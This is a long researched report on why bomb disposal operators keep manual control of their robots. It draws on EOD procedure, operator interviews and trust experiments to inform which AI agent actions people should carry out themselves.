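# Why bomb disposal operators and other experts keep manual control, and which AI agent actions people should carry out themselves

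## What bomb disposal operators do and what can be automated

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the profession that finds, identifies and makes safe bombs, mines and unexploded munitions. Armies, navies, police forces and the humanitarian organisations that clear land after a war all have EOD teams. These teams began using robots in the 1970s, and today a robot usually reaches a suspicious object before any person does. But a person usually steers the robot manually, especially while the team is disabling the device.

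People who deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software or equipment, face a related choice. They have to decide which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's permission first, and which a person should carry out. Bomb disposal is a useful comparison because operators have worked with robots for half a century and have good reason to stay away from the blast, yet they still control the robots manually. This may be justified or just habit, and judging which requires some knowledge of the job.

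### From the first report to the final check

Most public guidance on procedure is about improvised explosive devices (IEDs), which are bombs built outside a weapons factory. The United Nations (2018) sets disposal standards for teams working under its authority. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) wrote its *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* for mine-clearance organisations.

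Police or soldiers first clear the area and close it off, and the United Nations forbids any action on the device until they have done so. Where evacuation is impossible, the team takes other protective measures. The operator, who decides what to do about the device, works from a control point at a distance.

The next step is reconnaissance, and almost all modern bomb squads rely on a robot for their first good look at the object, according to HowStuffWorks' *How Controlled Detonations Work*. The setting matters as much as the object. The United Nations treats it as a different job depending on whether the device is in open country, inside a building or blocking a convoy, and it lets only its most advanced teams handle devices that block convoys.

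Then a person or a machine has to approach the device. The United Nations ranks remote means first, followed by semi-remote means, in which the operator goes forward briefly to set up equipment and then works it from further back. Working on the device by hand is the last resort.

During diagnosis the operator works out what the object is, what could set it off and how to deal with it. GICHD advises operators to split the plan into phases, choose a remote or manual approach for each phase, and write down both the worst and the most likely outcomes. Some facts emerge only after the team has acted, so the operator then revises the plan. The United Nations standards are based on the premise that "every IEDD task is unique" (IEDD is IED disposal) and warn organisations against "templated drills".

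In the render-safe step, the team acts on the device to stop it working. GICHD warns that anything that physically changes a device's state could set it off, so an error here can cause the explosion the team is trying to prevent. This makes the step the clearest case of an irreversible action, meaning one whose harm nobody can undo in time. By contrast, a team that drives a robot down the wrong corridor loses a few minutes.

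Afterwards, the team checks that the device has been neutralized. GICHD prefers that a robot or drone inspect it first, and requires a waiting period before the operator approaches. The team then records and recovers the components if it can do so without endangering anyone.

When the robot cannot do the job, the operator puts on a protective suit and walks to the device alone. Bomb technicians call this the long walk. The suit weighs more than 80 pounds (about 36 kilograms), according to Police1, a website for American police officers. The United Nations allows only one person at a time in the danger area during a render-safe procedure. That person must normally observe a waiting period before setting out, must spend as little time as possible near the device, and must return to remote means as soon as practicable.

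A technician named Goetz, who trained at the US government's Hazardous Devices School in 1979, told Police Magazine that the emphasis then was on disarming devices by hand, with pliers, a knife, a roll of duct tape and perhaps a flak jacket. The profession has since moved people away from the bomb wherever it could. In an interview for *New system seeks to upgrade explosive ordnance disposal robots, aid technicians* (Dunn, 2024), US Air Force team leader Daniel Trombone called it critical that technicians solve as many problems as they can with the robot before exposing themselves to danger.

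### Distance and autonomy

In bomb disposal, "automation" can mean either distance, where the person is away from the blast, or autonomy, where the machine chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one.

The earliest bomb disposal robots kept operators away from the bomb but had no autonomy. Operators worked the first Wheelbarrow units, in the 1970s, by pulling on ropes, according to the trade publication Army Technology. An airliner's autopilot is the opposite case, since software flies the aircraft while the pilot sits inside it. In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) provisionally define autonomy as "the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input", though they acknowledge that the field is far from agreed on a definition. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard,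 similarly uses "automation" for a device that independently does what a person formerly did. By either definition, a robot controlled with a joystick automates very little, however advanced its hardware.

Bomb disposal operators avoid "manual action" but keep manual control, because the two terms mean different things. In EOD, a manual action changes the state of the device while the operator is close to it, and GICHD tells its readers not to neutralise devices that way. A "manual approach" only means that the operator has walked forward from the control point. Manual control, in the ordinary engineering sense, means that a person directs the machine's movements from any distance.

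A bomb disposal operator behind the cordon is equally safe whether they steer the robot's arm themselves or let a program do it. Fear of the blast therefore explains why operators want distance, but not why they keep manual control. Their reason must lie in the quality of the work or in their attitude to machines.

Autonomy can still indirectly help keep people away from bombs. Joseph Dyer, then chief operating officer of the robot maker iRobot, gave an example in a 2010 Scientific American interview, *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?* At that time, a robot that lost its radio link stopped, and somebody had to go out and fetch it. Software that drives the robot back to its last point of contact makes that trip unnecessary. An operator who refused such software would accept more danger in exchange for control.

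### Four functions, and who performs them

Bomb disposal has too many stages to classify the whole job as automated or not. Engineers still use a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be highly automated in one function and mostly manual in another.

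On a bomb disposal call, a camera that scans a street without anyone pointing it automates information gathering, and software that marks a shape in the image as a probable mine automates analysis. Choosing an action means deciding which tool to use and when, or whether to leave the object alone for now. Carrying out the action includes everything from driving to the device to operating the tool.

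Four working arrangements recur in the argument over human control, and the scheme shows how they differ.

| Arrangement | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Person, through the robot's sensors | Person | Person | Person, through the robot |
| Variable autonomy | Person or machine | Person or machine | Control can pass between them | Control can pass between them |
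| Human approval | Mostly machine | Mostly machine | Machine proposes, person permits | Machine |
| Human execution | Machine may help | Machine may help | Person | Person; the machine lacks the power |

In teleoperation, a person controls each movement of a machine from a distance. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, a 2019 paper on rescue robots, describes a continuous data link between the robot and its operator's station, through which the operator directly controls every function.

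Under variable autonomy, control can pass between a person and a machine during a task. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) lists three forms. In shared control, the operator steers while software keeps the robot away from obstacles. In human-initiative control, the operator decides when to switch between steering and delegating. In mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the software can make the switch.

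Human approval means that the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person permits it. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) describes a two-armed robot that works this way. The software computes the next movement and animates it over a three-dimensional picture of the scene. The operator can replay the animation before approving or rejecting the plan. After rejecting it, the operator can position the robot's hands themselves and return to the suggested sequence later. The known hazard of approval is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it enough.

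Human execution means that a person judges the situation and performs the action, and that the machine cannot perform it on its own. A person's approval alone is not enough. The person can be far from the bomb. An operator who fires a tool through a robot is still executing the action, provided that no software on board could have fired it unprompted. The first two functions can also be heavily automated. Operators keep manual control as long as they choose and carry out the actions themselves, however many sensors and recognition programs their squad uses.

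### What the robots do by themselves in late 2026

Armed forces have mainly been buying remote-controlled robots, which sellers promote for their strength, reach and touch. L3Harris (2026), an American defence company, announced in January 2026 that the US Navy and Marine Corps had ordered 34 of its T7 robots, with deliveries to begin that year. The T7 is a tracked vehicle that weighs 710 pounds (about 320 kilograms), according to DefenseScoop's *L3Harris lands EOD disposal robot award for the Navy and Marine Corps*. DefenseScoop reported the order alongside new concern about blast injuries. American technicians had remote systems throughout the post-2001 wars, but many of those robots could do little, and technicians were still routinely exposed to blasts.

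Australia's forces have now received T7s and the smaller T4, as L3Harris announced in May 2026, and Britain ordered 50 T4s in 2024. The British government's announcement, *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army* (2024), emphasises haptic feedback, which gives operators a sense of touch through the controls so that they can "feel" their way through the work. DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's procurement arm, says in *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces* that the feedback is meant to maximise control in high-risk situations. None of these announcements describes a robot choosing an action. The money has gone into teleoperation, which had room to improve. As recently as January 2024, Dunn reported, US EOD teams were steering by flat camera images that gave them no sense of depth.

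Robots have done more in trials. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran four days of tests, which the Ministry of Defence reported in a February 2025 release (reprinted in full in ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation*). Robots opened and closed doors "autonomously", in the ministry's word. They also climbed stairs, inspected IEDs and fired the tools that disable them, in one case from a robot dog. MCL (2025), the British company that fitted out the robot dog, advertised both autonomous navigation and safety "through remote operation". Neither the ministry nor MCL claimed that software had chosen when to fire, though headlines about robot dogs defusing bombs suggest that the machine decides.

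Automation of sensing and recognition has advanced faster. The same Dstl tests used drones with AI to spot threats and to watch the cordon for people. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* (Dstl, April 2026) describes a trial lasting several weeks with 33 Engineer Regiment, a British Army bomb disposal and search unit. Staff laid out dozens of replica mines and munitions over varied ground, small drones sent back sensor data, and soldiers used AI tools to locate and identify the objects. Dstl also showed that it could quickly retrain the AI models on new types of threat. In the four-function scheme, these systems substantially automate gathering and analysis but do not further automate choice or execution.

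There is more interest in autonomy for underwater work. The US Navy has extended a prototype programme with Greensea IQ that combines autonomous operation with automatic target recognition for EOD technicians, according to Defense Advancement's *U.S. Navy Extends Autonomy Program for Subsea EOD*. Radio travels badly through water, which probably makes continuous steering less attractive. Some automation on land also comes close to the render-safe step. Robotic aiming and automated threat recognition were tested at the National Robot Rodeo, an annual contest for bomb squads, according to NSWC Indian Head Division's *NSWC IHD's Role at National Robot Rodeo Vital to Influence Future EOD* (2024).

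The newest design is Roger, a humanoid robot for bomb disposal, oil rigs and other dangerous sites, which the San Francisco start-up Minerva Humanoids announced in October 2026. Software handles balance, navigation and recovery from falls, while a specialist wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and does the fine work with its hands, according to Dina (2026), in *Minerva Humanoids raises $10M for humanoids that do dangerous jobs*. The company's press release, *Minerva Humanoids Emerges From Stealth With $10M Pre-Seed Round* (2026), promises customers "full control" from a safe distance. Dominic Asquith, Minerva's head of hazardous operations and a British special forces veteran, told Dina that many people have to walk up to the bomb themselves because the task needs two hands and their tracked robots have only one arm.

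That argument comes from someone with a commercial interest in the robot, and the evidence for Roger is still thin. Minerva has shown it at NATO's EOD centre in Slovakia, and paid pilots were due to start in autumn 2026. Antipov (2026) noted in *Roger* that the company has not disclosed the robot's running time, speed, payload or precision, and that its claims rest on demonstrations and early tests rather than long use in the field. Still, Minerva was founded to automate dangerous work, and it chose to automate Roger's legs and leave control of the hands to a person. That division may change, since Minerva also has a two-year research project with the university MBZUAI that covers the move from teleoperation to greater autonomy.

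Dyer expected in 2010 that robots would soon take over part of their own navigation, "like cruise control", and would later complete whole missions. Arkin and Sukhatme saw "tremendous scope" in 2015 for autonomy to shorten EOD tasks and to let one technician run several vehicles. The predictions about driving have largely come true, at least in trials, but there has been very little progress in automating the manipulation of objects.

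### Aversion or sound judgement

Automation aversion means rejecting a machine even when evidence shows it would do better than the person. Bomb disposal operators' preference for manual control may be an example of this, or it may be a sound response to the task.

Some evidence does point towards aversion. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues tested their approval system with twelve experienced robot operators, six of them with EOD expertise. When the software proposed the movements, the operators bumped the target object less often than under direct teleoperation, took about as long, and reported a lighter workload. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) reports that in building work, semi-autonomous control succeeded more often and finished sooner than teleoperation, and full automation did best. Pure teleoperation rarely succeeded when two arms had to work together,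 which casts some doubt on a robot like Roger that offers two-handed work by headset.

Both experiments, however, tested the software on tasks it had been prepared for. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues used movements that the system had learned from a demonstration of the same task, and the construction robot did its best work under predefined laboratory conditions. A bomb disposal team faces an improvised device, perhaps of a kind it has never seen. The team needs a representative track record, meaning past trials under conditions like those in which the machine will be used. Success with cylinders and cabinets in a laboratory is weak evidence of how the machine would perform in the render-safe step.

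Operators also seem open to using new technology. Those who attended the 2025 Dstl trials praised it. Ten teams tried out new equipment at the National Robot Rodeo in August 2026, and their feedback directly affects what the US armed services buy, according to a bomb technicians' association official quoted by NSWC Indian Head Division (2026). This shows that operators are willing to adopt machines. But if they were prejudiced against autonomy, that would affect purchases too, and the robots in service would then be poor evidence of what robots can do.

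The operators' reasons for keeping manual control need to be examined on their merits, as do the conditions under which keeping it is rational. To show that operators keep control of the render-safe step out of aversion to automation, a trial would have to find that software handles unfamiliar devices better than an experienced operator at the controls. The public announcements about the Dstl trials, the T7 and Roger include no such comparison.

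## What operators say in interviews

Bomb disposal operators have given their views on robots in interviews, at a conference with manufacturers and in online posts. Nearly all of them were describing robots that a person steered throughout. Their testimony is good evidence of why they want a robot between themselves and the bomb, and of what steering one is like. It is weaker evidence of whether they would let software perform the render-safe step, because the robots they knew could not do that unaided.

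### Carpenter's 23 interviews

The fullest account is Carpenter's doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), for which she interviewed 23 members of US military EOD units about the robots they used every day. She recruited them in 2011 through Facebook and LinkedIn groups, emails to ordnance companies, and flyers in veterans' hospitals and near bases. Referrals from participants worked best. She had not planned to study EOD alone, but her first contacts came from that community, and so did everyone who followed. The 23 participants were 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, with an average of 13 years' military service. Fifteen had served in the Army.

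Each participant filled in a questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes, in person or over Skype. Carpenter and a colleague separately labelled the passages of each transcript by topic and compared their labels. Two serving EOD members then checked the findings. The participants have pseudonyms, such as Jed and Simon.

Carpenter studied how people relate to their robots and whether attachment to a robot affects their decisions. She was not studying which tasks they would hand over to software. She excluded anyone whose only experience was with drones or fully autonomous robots, which suited her purpose but left a sample of people who knew remote-controlled machines. She calls these machines "semiautonomous", though she notes that they relied on a person for guidance.

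### Sending the robot first

The interviewees agreed that a robot should go instead of a person whenever possible. "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable," said Rashad, an Army staff sergeant. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said that without a robot he would have to put on the bomb suit and go himself. Brady, another soldier, recalled times when nobody knew what pulling on part of a device would do. His team sent the robot to pull it because losing a robot was much better than losing a person.

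Five EOD specialists who had served in Iraq gave robot manufacturers a similar message at a 2006 conference, Magnuson reported in *Fearless warriors*. One of them, Bryan Bymer of the US Navy, was on a team that answered 500 calls between April and October 2005 and made 328 IEDs safe. He said the robots had "most definitely" saved lives.

Buyers still want equipment that lets technicians work at a distance. *Fla. Police Force Adds New Robots to Boost Bomb Squad Safety* (2026) reports that police in West Palm Beach used a $600,000 federal grant for X-ray tools and two new robots, so that technicians could investigate devices from further away.

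Some technicians think that certain jobs must be done by hand. In *Ground Robotics in the Public Safety Market*, a 2013 presentation about American police bomb squads, Bundy quotes an anonymous technician on Reddit who wrote that some devices need "a delicate human touch" and that using a robot on them was like driving a nail with a sledgehammer. But the same technician praised robots for making the work easier and safer. The objection is to a clumsy gripper, so a more dexterous remote-controlled arm might resolve it.

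### Unreliable equipment

Carpenter's interviewees were often exasperated by their robots. Sarah, an Army specialist, described losing the link for two or three seconds and no longer knowing which way the robot was facing. Aaron's robot would sometimes spin in circles, and he never learned why. Mino, an Air Force sergeant, had little confidence in a robot that lost battery power and swerved into walls. Jeremy said that robots lost their connection or got stuck, and that the tube carrying the firing signal to an explosive charge could tangle around them. Somebody then had to walk out to fix the problem, which was the trip the robot was meant to prevent. When Jeremy later read his words, he asked Carpenter to change "you always have problems" to "can".

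Other sources from the period agree. Bundy, who managed research for a US counter-terrorism office, reported that even well-maintained robots often broke down and that their power supplies usually ran short. The Iraq veterans Magnuson heard in 2006 liked the Talon because it was ready as soon as they arrived. The PackBot took 90 to 120 seconds to start, which felt very long with insurgents around them. A third model, the Vanguard, performed badly on Iraqi terrain.

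These were faults in remote-controlled robots, so they cannot explain why anyone would prefer remote control to autonomy. The lost radio link is even an argument for autonomy, since an autonomous robot could drive itself back into contact, as in Dyer's example. The faults may still be indirectly connected to the preference, because someone who has watched a robot spin without a command has reason to doubt that a more complicated program will work as intended. But Aaron did not draw that conclusion himself.

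The complaints are also old. By 2011, Jeremy already thought robots had improved a great deal since the Iraq war began. According to the British announcement reprinted by ASDNews, the robots in the 2025 Dstl trials could reliably make delicate, precise movements.

Many operators in the field cannot yet choose the automation that researchers have demonstrated. *ASAP-MO* (2025) presents a remote-control system for a pair of robots. Soldiers who were shown the system, and who already operated a large and a small robot together, said that their own robots still needed a cable and that they often had to drive back along their route before they could explore further. *Lessons from the Field* (2026), which covers the use of robots in an industrial emergency, reports that robots in research laboratories offer significantly more help with exploring, moving and handling objects than the robots on sale.

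### Poor perception through cameras

An operator sees only what the robot's cameras show. Bundy noted that dust, water drops, window glare and tinted glass can spoil the picture, and that a camera's position can restrict the robot's arm. In September 2013 the board that represents American bomb squad commanders asked for three-dimensional vision for driving, handling objects and aiming the tools that disable a bomb. Dunn reported that US military teams were still working from flat images more than ten years later.

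*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise with KHG, the organisation that responds to nuclear accidents in Germany. The researchers trained as robot operators themselves. In the main task, the operator drove a robot to a mock-up room and pulled the door open with a wire loop. The operator then had to find an object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container and drive out again. A second robot followed to provide an outside view.

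Three people attempted the task and took about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed a spotter standing nearby to guide them as they brought the robot out. Nobody could have stood there in a real radiation accident. The researchers concluded that the operator's mental load limited performance most. KHG's experienced operators would presumably have done better, but the exercise suggests that people keep manual control for reasons other than ease.

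In recent studies, workers in related professions also put information among their top priorities. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025), a survey in several countries, emergency workers most valued knowing what an object was, where it was relative to other things and what danger it posed. For *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (2026), Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues interviewed ten mine rescue personnel and specialists, who said they needed live data on the situation and displays they could customise. No comparable interview study of bomb technicians seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

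Bad pictures are a reason to improve the sensors. They justify manual control only if a person interprets them better than software does, and none of these studies compared the two.

### Unfamiliar devices

Even with a perfectly reliable robot and excellent cameras, a team would still face bombs that none of its members had seen before. Simon, an experienced Marine, told Carpenter that as he walked towards a device, he rehearsed what he would do if one thing or another happened. He also asked himself whether he could change the plan, using only the tools he was carrying, if the device turned out to be the opposite of what the team had expected. He said "there are no real right answers" when teams argue over method.

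Leon, a Navy technician, said that hardly anyone is good at everything. One person knows landmines, another knows chemical weapons or bombs dropped from aircraft, and teammates defer to whoever knows most about the object in front of them.

Bomb makers also respond to what the teams do. The specialists on Magnuson's panel said insurgents watched them constantly and planted dummy bombs, apparently to study their methods. The insurgents also piled rocks and lumps of concrete near real bombs to obstruct the robots and keep the teams on site longer. Jed, a Navy team leader, told Carpenter that his teams talked through every mission after returning, partly because the enemy's tactics kept changing.

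A program that handled last year's devices well may fail on one that somebody has since redesigned to defeat the usual procedure, so its track record is no longer a reliable guide to how it will perform. People can also misjudge a new device. The interviews contain no count of how often operators did, and operators killed by their mistakes could not be interviewed.

### Responsibility

US military EOD teams encourage every member to comment on a plan, but the team leader decides and, if necessary, makes the long walk. Simon said of the pressure, "I've got to make that decision, and I've gotta make it now." Carpenter found, though, that everyone she interviewed felt some ownership of the outcome.

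The interviewees described how people share decisions with one another, so applying their words to software is an inference. Still, it is easy to see why people in their position would want manual control.

*Human-Machine Teaming*, an article on the website of NATO's EOD Centre of Excellence, expects AI to study sensor data and past incidents, and to predict how a bomb is probably built and what may happen. It argues that operators "must retain the final decision" so that the team does not overlook rare or worst-case possibilities. It also advises teams to preserve their manual skills for emergencies.

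According to a disclaimer, the article gives its author's personal views, which do not necessarily reflect NATO's position. The phrase "final decision" also leaves open who should act, since it could mean that a person approves the action or carries it out.

### Professional identity

Some operators link control to their sense of who they are. David, a 22-year-old Army sergeant, called a robot "just an extension of my hands", and the technician Bundy quotes called it "an extension of you". Simon said, partly as a joke, that you could tell who was operating a robot from the way it worked.

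Carpenter asked Jed to describe the perfect robot for EOD work. He had thought about the question before, because he had served on a committee that reviewed military equipment. He wanted "a full human avatar", a remote-controlled version of himself with all his abilities and perhaps a few mechanical improvements. He would see through it in virtual reality and do exactly what was needed without the limits of his own body. He would still work in a team, ideally with two avatars at the bomb so they could help each other.

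Jed's wish closely fits the evidence on distance and control. Free to choose any robot, he wanted one that would go to the bomb while he controlled its every movement. Carpenter thinks he took this idea unusually far, but that others wanted to go in the same direction. Other interviewees asked for humanlike hands and for better sound and pictures. However, Jed was designing an ideal tool, and nobody had offered him a robot that could reliably disable bombs without him.

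Carpenter partly explains these remarks with Belk's 1988 argument that people extend their sense of self into things they control. If that is right, operators who handed the controls to software would lose part of their sense of self as well as a task. Her interviewees also liked being challenged. Roy, of the Air Force, recalled a posting with only one recorded call-out in two years and said he struggled to find any satisfaction in the job. Pride in difficult work could make people unwilling to give it up, even when someone or something else does it better, but it could equally make them practise until they were very good at it.

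### Where operators accept autonomy

When operators can use some autonomy, they tend to accept part of it. In *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders*, Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues (2024) tested a four-legged robot with four Dutch police officers who find and dismantle illegal drug laboratories, which can contain toxic or explosive chemicals. The robot searched a mock laboratory by itself for three hazards while the officers supervised. An officer then put on a virtual-reality headset and used the robot's arm to place a bottle representing a toxic chemical in a waste box.

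The officers liked being able to adjust how much the robot did alone, because they could take over when needed. They were glad to let it drive itself back to the start or on to an unexplored room. They also valued that it could return to radio range by itself, which addresses one of the main complaints of Carpenter's interviewees. But the test treated autonomy as the default and remote control as the backup, which the officers found a big step from their current practice. They felt more comfortable with "teleoperation first, autonomy second".

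That preference is about who has control by default, and it still allows plenty of automation. It comes from four people who had five minutes of instruction and gave their opinions to the system's own developers. Longer experience might have strengthened or weakened their preference.

American bomb squad commanders took a similar position more than ten years earlier. According to Bundy, the board that asked for three-dimensional vision in 2013 also wanted robots that could sense and avoid obstacles, and kits to add this ability to existing robots. It also asked for a more dexterous gripper with force feedback. The commanders wanted some automation in driving and better manual control in handling objects, roughly the division that Minerva later chose for Roger.

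KHG was more conservative. All its robots were fully teleoperated, with no autonomous functions. Chiou and colleagues found that the organisation cared most about reliability, preferred simple systems that were easy to learn, and was wary of new technology that nobody had systematically evaluated. Yet its professional operators were open to adding autonomy gradually while a person stayed involved. These findings came from informal conversations, and the researchers were advocates of variable autonomy.

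In some earlier deployments, responders came closer to actually refusing autonomy. They worked by teleoperation alone even though their robots had some autonomous functions, which Chiou and colleagues attribute to a lack of trust. Responders who had taken part in research projects were more likely to use such functions.

*Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2021) reports the most sweeping rejection of new technology. Anderson and Mun informally interviewed a small group of serving troops and veterans who had relied on equipment that could badly hurt them if it failed. They identify the group as EOD technicians in the slides for their talk. The group preferred simple tools with only the features a mission required, and turned down new technology in favour of older systems they trusted. The interviewees thought that hands-on experience was critical for trust, and that a tool's reputation within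 the team mattered as much as personal experience.

The interviewees were talking about new technology in general, so their comments don't necessarily show an aversion to automation. Somebody who distrusts an untried robot may distrust it just as much when it is manually controlled. Trying equipment out and asking colleagues about it is also a sensible way to judge it when no better record exists. Events such as the National Robot Rodeo give operators some opportunity to do this. In August 2025, bomb disposal teams there tried products from 29 industry partners in nine scenarios, according to NSWC Indian Head Division (2025).

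Anderson and Mun note that their interviews may be biased, because several interviewees had been seriously injured when technology failed. Those people had more reason than most to be careful, but they may also have been more suspicious of technology than their colleagues. Anderson and Mun used the interviews only to find themes, and then planned experiments to test which systems EOD technicians would accept.

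### Stated reasons and real causes

People do not always know why they prefer something, and they may give the reason that sounds most professional. Evidence of this comes from the space industry, where some robot designers think their customers want control for its own sake. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals in November 2023 for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One said that people in the industry want to feel they can take control back, even though this "doesn't really offer anything" for safety. That person's company let people abort an operation to increase their trust in the system, although aborting at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. Another had given astronauts work that did not need them so that they would feel involved in the mission.

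If bomb disposal operators are like this, some of their practical objections may hide a wish to stay in charge. But the comparison is limited because the five interviewees were mostly managers and executives with engineering backgrounds. Only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, so much of this is what managers believe about operators. Some trusted software more than people, and one worried about a human operator "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and using up the fuel. One interviewee's company also had a practical reason to start with human control. It planned to rely heavily on people for its first mission and use the data to build autonomy for later ones.

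Carpenter's interviews have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Several participants named their robots, and Brady spoke endearments to his while he worked. They maintained that fondness for a robot did not affect their decisions when it was in danger, but Carpenter could not watch them on missions to check this. Brady did admit that after four months with one robot, he did not want to lose it and have to learn another's quirks. An operator who has spent years learning to work a robot's arm by hand could be just as reluctant to adopt new software, and might sincerely describe that reluctance as a concern about safety.

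## What experiments show about control and trust

Anderson and Mun planned an experiment after their interviews. In the resulting dissertation, finished in March 2021, Anderson concluded that the degree of automation made no difference to whether people came to trust a machine for dangerous work. People needed operational information about a system before they would trust it. This gives little support to the idea that people in dangerous jobs simply dislike autonomy, because they would then trust a machine less the more it did by itself.

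The detailed results had appeared two months earlier in *Learning While Doing* (2021), an issue of the US Defense Acquisition University's research journal. They are harder to interpret than the dissertation's conclusion suggests.

### Three machines and one questionnaire

The US Department of Defense collected the data while assessing three machines for a new, high-risk mission. One was directly controlled, one was remotely controlled and one was autonomous. Two randomly selected groups of 20 to 25 people from the same military unit heard the same classroom briefing and then rated all three machines. One group had the manufacturers' data sheets, while the other had the same facts rearranged under the headings of hardware, algorithms and links, which Anderson and Mun likened to a person's body, thoughts and senses. Six months later, 15 people from the unit trained on the machines for three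 days, tested them in the field for nine days, and answered the same questions the next day.

The questions came from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the late 1980s to predict whether people will adopt a technology. Participants rated how useful and easy to use each machine would be, and said whether they would use it given the chance. Anderson and Mun treated these answers as a measure of trust.

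Rearranging the facts had almost no effect. When Anderson and Mun compared the two classroom groups, the p-values ranged from 0.21 to 0.80. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) Hands-on testing had a larger but uneven effect. After the field trial, ratings of the directly controlled machine were very different from those of both classroom groups (p < 0.001). Ratings of the remote-controlled machine differed significantly from those of the data-sheet group (p = 0.014) but not from those of the other classroom group (p = 0.12). Ratings of the autonomous machine did not differ significantly from those of either group.

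Anderson and Mun also report in the DAU article that people rated the three machines differently, which seems to contradict the dissertation. Much of the conflict comes from when people gave their ratings. Before the field trial, people had only read about the machines and rated them much alike, with only 3 of 22 comparisons between machines having a p-value below 0.05. After people had used the machines in the trial, 16 of 21 comparisons did. Anderson's conclusion about automation therefore applies best to first impressions. The "operational information" that mattered probably includes what people learn by operating a machine, since tidier paperwork had so little effect.

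The article gives p-values without average ratings, so readers cannot tell which machine the testers liked best. Factors other than autonomy could also have caused the differences, because the machines were separate products and an awkward controller could have lowered a rating. The sample was smaller than Anderson and Mun wanted, and their tables contain 19 sets of answers, although the text mentions 15 testers. Different people took part in the classroom and in the field, so the experiment could not show whether anyone changed their mind.

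Most importantly, the study measured answers to a questionnaire, and no participant had to choose a machine for use on a live device. The article describes the participants only as members of a unit with a dangerous mission and does not say whether they disposed of bombs.

Anderson and Mun also tried to predict the field testers' ratings from the classroom ratings, and failed. They acknowledge that this was partly because the people were different. The failure is still a reason to be careful with what operators say about autonomous machines they have never used.

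### Trust ratings and actual use

People's trust in a machine may not match how much they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested this link with 17 active-duty military aviators. Each aviator handled four simulated flying tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others.

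The situation predicted how much the aviators used the system, but their general attitude to technology and their stated trust in the system did not. They were more likely to hand over tasks that changed constantly, such as tracking, and they accepted the system's prompts more often when their mental workload was high. Each 10% increase in use was associated with a rise of about one point in the task score. With only 17 aviators, the study could easily have missed a weak link between trust and use. But if the finding is right, a person's trust rating does not show whether they will accept or refuse a machine.

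The acceptance questions may also miss the most important concerns in a job like bomb disposal. In *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot*, a dissertation on robots in high-risk settings, Yagoda argued that acceptance models focus on usefulness and ease of use and tend to ignore barriers such as operational risk. A technician could find a robot useful and easy to use but still not let it near a detonator unsupervised.

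Anderson's result may not hold for other machines and users. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, compared young adults, older adults and military personnel. How much the technology's purpose affected trust depended on how reliable it was, who was using it, and whether it supplied information or made decisions.

### Driving with and without help

For *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues asked people to drive a simulated robot through a maze and back, in an experiment funded by the British Ministry of Defence. They got usable results from 23 people, most of whom had experience of driving, video games or mobile robots. Everyone had to pass a training course first.

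Each person made the trip in three ways. With the joystick, they steered the robot throughout. With autonomy, they clicked on a destination and the robot drove there. With variable autonomy, they could press a button to switch between the two.

The researchers hampered the robot and the driver in turn. In one part of the maze, they added noise to the robot's laser readings, which made it worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another part, the driver had to decide whether pairs of drawings showed the same object from different angles, and was told to prioritize this task over driving.

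| Control | Average time (seconds) | Average collisions | Perceived workload (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 429.6 | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy only | 483.9 | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Switching | 413.6 | 0.57 | 41.4 |

Switching was the fastest method and had about as few collisions as autonomy. Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were trying to drive and solve the puzzle at the same time. Autonomy was the slowest, but people found it the least demanding. Many participants found switching more stressful than autonomy but preferred it because it was more fun and kept them involved.

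The maze suited switching because the researchers had arranged for the robot to struggle in one place and the driver in another. On a real street, the difficulties are not so clearly separated. Even so, the experiment shows that trained people can judge when to hand over the driving and when to take it back. It also shows that constant manual control can have drawbacks. Chiou and colleagues point out that an EOD operator who has to answer a commander's question while driving is in a similar position to the people solving puzzles.

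### Searching with a team of robots

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) compared an expert operator with robots that searched real ground by themselves. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* analysed 16 missions based on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition in which teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks, drills and dummies representing survivors. The robots belonged to an Australian team that had tied for the top score in the final and lost on a tie-break.

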